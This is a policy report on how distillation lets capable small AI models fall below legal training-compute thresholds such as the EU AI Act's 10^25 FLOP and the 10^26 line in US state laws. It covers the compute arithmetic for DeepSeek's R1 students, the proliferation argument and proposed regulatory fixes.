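# Proliferation risk from capable small models distilled below compute thresholds

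## Compute thresholds, distilled models and the argument that links them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations; a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set one at 10^26. Distillation trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of another, usually a large one. It costs little, and the small model can acquire a good part of the large one's skill while its own training stays well below the threshold. Some researchers fear that this will lead to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities (abilities that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology or cyber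 attack) to people whom no developer or government supervises. Others think the fear is exaggerated, or that small models are worth the risk.

### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern for combining them. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The law-review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. FLOP per second, by contrast, is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the EU threshold.

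A rule of thumb gives the total without any counting:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) processed in training. Running one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as GPT-3, but it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute.

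### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for regulating by compute starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error (its loss) falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more capacity for harm. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but acknowledge that none of these relationships is precise, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

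Compute thresholds have practical advantages. A developer has to budget for chips before a large training run, so it knows in advance how much compute it will use, and duties can apply before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, for the chips alone, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges many of these advantages but advises against using compute alone, partly because more efficient algorithms keep making any fixed threshold outdated and partly because compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model.

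Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, a claim central to the dispute over distillation. Their reason is that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. Better algorithms weaken that relation over time, but they regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion. Distillation doesn't fit either part of this argument well. A developer can adopt it at any time for a single model, and that model needs less compute because someone has already used compute to train the teacher.

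### Teachers, students and open weights

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training, which has traditionally taken nearly all the compute, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or does well at one kind of task. A reasoning model has had further training to write out many intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming.

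In distillation, one model (the student) trains on examples supplied by another (the teacher). In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which requires more access than most companies give their customers. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers is cruder but can also work for language models, and anyone who can put questions to the teacher can collect those answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025, when it fine-tuned six existing models on text from its reasoning model R1 and published the resulting models. Meta or Alibaba had already pre-trained each of the six, which complicates any count of the compute used to produce a student.

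In this report, "weights" and "parameters" mean the same thing. A developer who releases open weights puts them online for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot take them back. Developers of closed models usually keep the weights on their own servers, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. A derivative model is one made by modifying published weights, as all six of R1's students were.

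### Four properties that often travel together

Discussions of proliferation tend to conflate four properties that actual models combine in different ways. A model is small if it fits on one consumer graphics card, which limits it to about 40 billion parameters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, sets the limit at 30 billion. A model is distilled if it learned from another model's outputs, and sub-threshold if its counted training compute is below a legal threshold, here the EU's. It is open if anyone can download its weights.

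| Model | Parameters | Small | Distilled | Below the EU's 10^25 | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Nano-2 | 3.25 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | No | No, by DeepSeek's account | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | No | No | No | Yes |

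DeepSeek-R1 took surprisingly little compute to train for its size. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but its "mixture of experts" design activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU line, and the later reasoning training added comparatively little. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters on every token. It trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, above the EU line, yet Meta published the weights. Gemini Nano, by contrast, is small enough to run on phones, but Google, which distilled it from larger Gemini models, did not release the weights for others to modify.

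A small model will almost certainly fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unless the law also counts the teacher's compute. A model with 40 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. However, a model below the threshold is not necessarily small, so the fact that R1 falls below it does not show that a laptop can run R1.

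### The argument in seven steps

No single author sets out the whole concern in this form. The steps below put its parts together, using the EU compute threshold.

1. A compute threshold rewards developers whose models stay below it, because they escape the duties that apply above it.
2. Distillation lets a developer keep much of a large model's capability in a sub-threshold student.
3. The capability that survives includes dangerous capability.
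4. Such students are cheap to run, on hardware that many people already own.
5. Developers readily release them as open weights.
6. Authorities can hardly trace who holds the copies, or what the holders have made from them.
7. The threshold therefore spreads the danger that its authors meant it to contain.

The idea that dangerous abilities spread as training gets cheaper predates the current generation of small models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in compute:

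p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips. The outer function f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the richest laboratories and reach everyone else later, which gives society time to prepare. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights irreversibly shortens that time.

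*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation by Kembery (2024), named this concern. Kembery argues that existing regulation rests on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which powerful models need huge data centers and belong to a few prominent companies. Under that paradigm, regulators have few actors to watch, a compute figure they can use as advance warning, and physical machines to inspect. He contrasts it with a "Proliferation" paradigm of five developments: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralized training and open weights. Hidden models are those that regulators overlook because they fall below a reporting threshold, go unreported above it, or are in another country. Augmented models are existing models that users improve through clever prompting or fine-tuning. Distillation contributes to proliferation because developers can fine-tune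 small models on the output of large ones. Kembery expects a "slipstream effect" in which each advance at the frontier also improves the models behind it.

He submitted the dissertation in July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1 and the smaller models distilled from it, so it is a forecast based on extrapolated trends. He cites one projection that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. He warns that the timing is unclear and that small models may have limits nobody has yet identified.

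In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) imagine a developer who trains a teacher model above the legal compute threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a distilled student that falls below. They estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten. This estimate is rough because it is based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and they concede that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure the saving. They also cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who observed in 2024 that the EU's threshold gives companies a reason to tune models to fall below it, whether or not the models become any safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through chips, accepts their point about distillation and lists it among the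 structural threats to hardware-level governance.

More recent work raises the concern that distillation may not carry over safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that "capability is more portable than control", meaning that a student can learn the teacher's skills without the refusals and monitoring that surrounded the teacher. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also warns that students often lose their teacher's safety training, but it relies on other people's experiments for this claim, and its main subject is how to make a teacher's outputs less useful to would-be copiers.

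Puri supplies the most data. Among more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, the model size needed to reach a given middling score fell about tenfold in a year. He also simulated how much computing power disinformation, voice-cloning and similar campaigns would need, and found that nearly all would run on consumer hardware. But leaderboard scores overstate the ability of models whose developers train them for the test, and Puri admits that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns.

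Even if every premise holds, the first six steps don't establish the last one, that the threshold spreads the danger. Companies have commercial reasons to make small models, which cost less to serve, and Puri names market pressure as a force behind the trend. If they would have built the same models without a threshold, the threshold has missed the danger but not spread it. Showing that it spreads the danger would require finding developers who distilled, or distilled more, because of it. If the threshold only misses these models, it needs a supplement, but if it encourages developers to make them, it may need replacing.

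### The argument on the other side

Small models are weaker than large ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that training on reasoning chains reliably helps models with about 7 billion parameters or more, while smaller students tended to produce long, wrong chains that made them inaccurate and expensive to run. However, a 7-billion-parameter model still fits easily on a consumer graphics card, so this finding rules out only the smallest models as a concern. A student well behind the best models can still be dangerous, because harm depends on an absolute level of ability. Pilz and colleagues reply that whoever holds the stronger model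 can use it for defense, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do, though they doubt that this works as well in biology.

Capable small models would also exist anyway, because algorithms improve with or without a threshold. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. On this view, a distilled model should be assessed by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. That may be very little if many capable small models already exist.

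Defenders of thresholds give them a smaller role than they have in the seven-step argument. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and expect other regulation to address part of that risk. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that if a student model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP nearly equals its teacher, the EU may still classify it as high-impact on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

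Any attempt to suppress small models would also hinder legitimate uses. When Puri profiled ordinary workloads such as protein-structure prediction, each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns he had simulated, so controls strict enough to stop the campaigns would stop the science too. A small model can run on its owner's device, which keeps private data there, and may be easier for outsiders to audit. Open small models are particularly important for safety research. Researchers who want to trace how a model arrives at an answer, or test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, need weights they can inspect and retrain, and a university laboratory can rarely afford to do that with a model of several hundred billion parameters.

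## How training compute is counted when a model is distilled

Whether a distilled model falls below a threshold depends on which operations the law counts. For example, DeepSeek made the student model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in January 2025 from a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The computation behind it includes Alibaba's pre-training of the base model, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of that model, and DeepSeek's training of the teacher model, R1. Every current threshold counts the pre-training and the fine-tuning, but none clearly counts the teacher's training. New York has repealed the one clause that would have covered some student models because of their teachers.

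### What each law counts

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Recital 111 explains what "cumulative" covers. It is part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, the recital includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

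A teacher's written answers are synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, so the operations spent on producing them count. It is less clear whether the operations spent on training the teacher count. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address "model reuse", their term for distillation and related ways of building on existing models. A regulator could argue that training a teacher solely to improve a student enhances the student's capabilities and should therefore count. The argument is much weaker if the company also offers the teacher as a product.

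The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as the sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Providers of models in this tier have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy, and open-source developers are exempt from some of them. Llama 3 8B, trained with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, is well within this tier. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

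In the United States the thresholds are now in state law. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Its enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". So when DeepSeek fine-tunes an Alibaba model, Alibaba's pre-training counts toward the total. R1 does not fit the description of a preceding model, because DeepSeek used only R1's outputs to make the student and did not modify R1 itself. The definition does not mention synthetic data, which makes it narrower than the European one.

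New York's approach initially differed. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Knowledge distillation meant any supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

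Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the clause on distilled models when it repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's definition. The law firm Cooley confirms this in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

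Illinois has adopted the same formula in SB 315. The senate-passed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts the original run and later modifications toward 10^26. Latham & Watkins' alert on the enacted law, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, gives the same figure. Illinois adds an annual independent audit.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What goes into the count | Training of the teacher | Main duties begin |
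|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Pre-training, fine-tuning, generation of synthetic data | Not addressed | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Not mentioned | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in California | Clause on distilled models repealed | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Not mentioned | 1 January 2028 |

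The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Pistillo and Villalobos found no indication in the order of whether fine-tuning counted toward these thresholds. This was still unresolved when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

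### The arithmetic for one student

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started as Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives

6 × (32.5 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Both inputs may be slightly too high. Alibaba reports the 18 trillion tokens for the whole model family, so this model may have trained on fewer. The parameter count also includes about 1.5 billion parameters that only convert tokens into numbers and back. Excluding them lowers the total to 3.3 × 10^24, which doesn't change anything that follows.

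DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples but did not publish their average length. If the samples average 5,000 tokens and training makes two passes over the set, the model processes 8 billion tokens. This takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/2,200 of the pre-training compute. Even with 32,000-token samples and three passes, fine-tuning would add less than half a percent to the pre-training compute.

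The teacher's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as calculated earlier. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours provide an independent check. Pre-training took about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is believable for a well-run cluster. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the subsequent reasoning work for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, between 5 and 6 percent of the pre-training time. Producing the fine-tuning samples took about 5,000 of those hours.

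The European rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this does little to capture distillation. In this case, running the teacher to produce 800,000 answers took about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train it.

| What one counts | Total for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning alone | about 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning (the three US states) | 3.5 × 10^24 |
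| The same plus generating the samples (EU) | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| All of that plus the training of R1 | about 7 × 10^24 |

No row in the table reaches 10^25 FLOP. The teacher's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the US one, so DeepSeek did not start from a model that the law would have covered. The case does show that distillation can greatly improve a model's capability while adding very little to its compute count. Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version are the same size and have the same count to two significant figures, so a rule based only on total compute would treat them alike, even though the distilled version is far better at mathematics.

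Under the EU's one-third rule, DeepSeek would have had to spend about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the modification to become the provider of a new model, some 750 times what it did spend. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it used at least 15 percent of the original compute. They derive this threshold from published scaling data, in which about 14.4 percent more compute reduces a model's error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise. DeepSeek used less than 1/300 of that threshold amount. Both rules assume that the compute used for a modification is a fair guide to its effect. Pistillo and Villalobos have evidence that fine-tuning seldom alters a model's general abilities, though they acknowledge a case in which 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute improved performance drastically. Training on a good teacher model's reasoning also seems to improve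 performance drastically with little compute.

### What the dates imply about incentives

DeepSeek released R1 and the models distilled from it on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump revoked the executive order. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began more than six months later. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. California's duties began almost a year after the release.

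The models distilled from R1 cannot support the first step of the proliferation argument, that thresholds reward developers for staying below them, because DeepSeek avoided no duty by distilling. Chip prices and American controls on exporting chips to China explain DeepSeek's low compute use well enough. Although the AI Act had been public since mid-2024 and DeepSeek could have planned for it, a company that wanted to use as much compute as the threshold allowed would have had little reason to stop at a third of it. Better evidence would be a cluster of models just below 10^25 after August 2025, or company documents that mention the threshold as a reason for a design.

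The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on which duties a developer avoids, and in the American states these are lighter than they might appear. The original RAISE Act forbade large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the amendments removed this prohibition and the annual audit, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The remaining duties are mostly to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and give notice of serious incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million owe the framework, and a company of that size seems unlikely to redesign its flagship model to avoid publishing one. The European duties are heavier, with fines of up to 3 percent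 of worldwide turnover, so if any threshold is influencing developers' decisions, it is most likely the European one.

### Adding the teacher to the count

The obvious fix is to count the teacher's training as part of the student's. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends this as part of a broader principle that developers should count all the resources they use on a project, including those used on discarded experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to exclude discarded branches of development and count only end-to-end training. Casper and colleagues think such narrow accounting invites "creative compliance".

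Their example is DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that shares a base with R1. DeepSeek put its cost at under $6 million, but that figure left out the training of an R1-series model from which V3 had learned. They infer that the true cost was much greater. DeepSeek later estimated that R1's reasoning work cost $294,000, which makes the gap look smaller, but this estimate excludes failed experiments and earlier models. Adding up the training of a model and its ancestors also risks counting the same run twice, because V3 learned from an R1-series model and the R1 that DeepSeek published was built from V3's base.

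Casper and colleagues make an exception for open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because records of how these were made are often poor and anyone can already use them. Under this exception, the count for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B excludes Alibaba's pre-training, because DeepSeek downloaded that model, and includes R1's training, because DeepSeek did it. The total is still at least 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but almost all of them are different operations from before. If a university had downloaded both models and produced the same student, its count would be a few times 10^21 at most. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might limit the exception by still counting whatever the same developer had released within the previous six months or so.

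The reasoning behind the exception is sound about capability but weaker about access. R1's weights were already public, but few people could run a model with 671 billion parameters. Many people who could not run R1 can use a student model that runs on a home computer.

Laws use training compute because it rises with capability, but a total dominated by the teacher's compute indicates almost nothing about what the student can do. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. With the teacher included, that model's total is above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times that of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. A student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would count as a 10^26 FLOP model however little it had learned.

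Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler rule, which would apply the same duties to every student as to its teacher whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, with no need to add their compute together. They are targeting developers who never market the teacher. The state laws have since covered the teacher in that scenario, but not the student. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model, and a large frontier developer must report regularly on the catastrophic risks of using the model internally.

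New York's repealed clause was a version of this proposal, but it would have done little about small models. DeepSeek valued V3's training at $5.6 million of rented chips. At that rate, the clause's $5 million floor corresponds to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 40-billion-parameter student would have to train on more than 12 trillion tokens to reach it. Since the Act priced only the "final training run", a student made by fine-tuning an existing model would probably have counted at the cost of the fine-tuning, which was a few thousand dollars for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The clause would have applied to expensive mid-sized products that large American companies distill from their own flagships. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique written before the repeal, calls the clause a "trap", but it was unlikely to affect hobbyists and small laboratories.

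Neither rule would have covered R1's students, because R1 itself was below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal would have covered some of them. It would divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, which lowers the EU's to 10^24. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is above that threshold, but the three smallest of the six students, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, are still below it. The factor of ten is larger than the factor of two and a half in the direct comparison they plot, where models distilled with a method called MiniLLM matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. At the other extreme, they cite a student trained with 50 times less compute than a comparison model.

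A bigger problem is deciding which models count as distilled. Developers now routinely train on other models' output, sometimes unknowingly, since the web is full of it. If any amount counts, the lower threshold applies to nearly every developer, and the EU has in effect moved its general threshold to 10^24. If only substantial use counts, regulators need to define how much is substantial. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden manageable because fewer than 40 organizations had trained models above 10^24 at the end of 2024, but that number has almost certainly grown since.

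### Testing models, or designating them

Another approach is to regulate models by what they can do. In 2024, California considered combining this with a compute threshold. A May draft of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute threshold would have fallen automatically as algorithms improved. The final bill went back to fixed numbers.

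A capability trigger is a natural way to cover distilled models because it applies regardless of which model they were trained from, but somebody has to test each model first. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Requiring tests only for models with dangerous capabilities doesn't work, because nobody knows which models those are until they are tested, and requiring tests for all models would burden tens of thousands of students and hobbyists. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute as a first filter. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, and three criteria it must consider also favor compute: whether developers can tell beforehand if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

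The EU can avoid mass testing because the Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The AI Act's criteria include benchmark results, number of parameters, types of input and output, and number of users. Designation suits a surprisingly capable student model better than any recalculation of its training compute, and it requires no change in the law.

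Designation comes late, however, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which may learn of the model only when it is publicly released. If the weights are open, other people will already have copies by then. The criteria for reach include registered users, but people who download weights from a public website do not register with the developer. It is also unclear whom the Commission would hold responsible for a model like R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, because DeepSeek is not the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule.

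American states have nothing comparable. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute. BurgherGray doubts that New York, even with such a power, could compel a Chinese developer with no American presence to hand over records or pay a penalty. The same problem applies to every fix in this section, especially those aimed at open models, whose developers may have no customers in the state.

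### Regulating the company instead

If models are so hard to classify, the law could regulate their developers instead. Casper and colleagues briefly suggest that policymakers might prefer to regulate developers or "model families", since two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, but they do not work out how. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a fuller case for regulating developers in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company that spent more than the set amount would owe duties for its work as a whole. It could not avoid oversight of a student model by making it small, and nobody would need to decide whether the teacher's compute counted toward the student's total.

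The $500 million revenue test in the state laws applies to companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations, and it determines the extent of their duties for their frontier models. A student model below that threshold is not covered, even if the largest laboratory in the country makes it. A modest amendment could extend the framework and reporting duties to every general model that such a company releases, which would cover distilled models from the companies with the best teacher models.

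A company trigger would exempt small developers, who are the main concern of the proliferation argument. Distillation appeals to developers without much money. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of OpenAI's models that a team of six produced. Model families are no easier to define, because R1's students were distilled from DeepSeek's model but built on base models from Alibaba or Meta. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could require further legislation.

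### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Distillation is only one of the ways to reduce the compute needed to train a given capability. In *The Closing Window*, which considers how governments could lose the option of halting AI development, Barnett (2026) examines a regime that bans training above a set amount of compute. Such a regime works only as long as advanced models need large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor and models trained below the limit stay harmless. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

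A tenfold saving, the most that Pistillo and Villalobos credit to distillation, equals about two years of progress at the low end of that range and seven months at the high end. Some of the measured progress may itself come from distillation, so adding the two could count some savings twice. But the comparison makes the distillation loophole look less unusual. A threshold will fail without timely revision even if nobody distills models, and timely revision will also account for distillation.

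Reasoning models create another gap, because they do better by computing more for each answer and none of these laws counts that computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can substitute for a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute, and an even larger one in mathematics and programming. They expect cost to limit the practice, since the developer or user must pay for the extra computation with every question.

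Barnett proposes lowering the threshold as training costs fall, but he acknowledges that compute-based control would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, a lower threshold would cover a great deal of harmless work, which Puri's measurements suggest can need more compute than the misuse regulators want to stop. The stakes are different under current law, because Barnett is writing about a prohibition, whereas California loses a disclosure when a model falls below its threshold. He notes that comprehensive monitoring of training matters less to regimes based on liability or reporting.

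It is also far from certain that legislators will lower their thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and those improvements could justify raising or lowering it. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and critic of fixed thresholds, proposed in 2024 that thresholds should move with the field, for instance by covering a top percentile of each year's models. The California Department of Technology's annual review is similarly meant to keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Because frontier training runs keep growing, a threshold that follows them will rise, and a 32-billion-parameter student will be further below it each year, regardless of its capabilities.

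## What distillation passes from a large model to a small one

The second step of the proliferation argument is that a student below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can keep much of its teacher's capability. The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 support this in mathematics and programming, where the 32-billion-parameter student solved nearly as many competition problems as R1 itself. DeepSeek published no results for its students on factual knowledge or long tasks.

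### Two ways to copy a model

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the one token that did come next in a piece of text, and raises that token's probability. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the teacher's probabilities take the place of the single right answer. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

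loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

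Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 90 percent to Canberra, 8 percent to Sydney and 2 percent to Melbourne, and the student assigns 60, 30 and 10. If the text continues with "Canberra", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, which depends only on the student's probability for Canberra. The distillation loss is 0.60, and the student can reduce it to its minimum of 0.38 only by matching all three of the teacher's probabilities. The student therefore learns from each token which mistakes are plausible as well as which answer is right.

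This method works best when both models divide text into the same tokens. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use it in the later stages of training.

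The cruder method is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. A written answer carries less information, because it contains only one of the tokens the teacher might have chosen at each point, but the method works between any two language models. DeepSeek chose this method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, the training set had about 800,000 samples, mostly worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens, close to the 5,000 assumed in the previous section. DeepSeek trained each student on the set two or three times. It skipped reinforcement learning, although it expected this to improve the students substantially, so their scores probably understate what R1 could have taught them.

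### How much of R1 its students kept

AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and a Codeforces rating works like a chess rating for competitive programmers. DeepSeek itself reported all the scores below.

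| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
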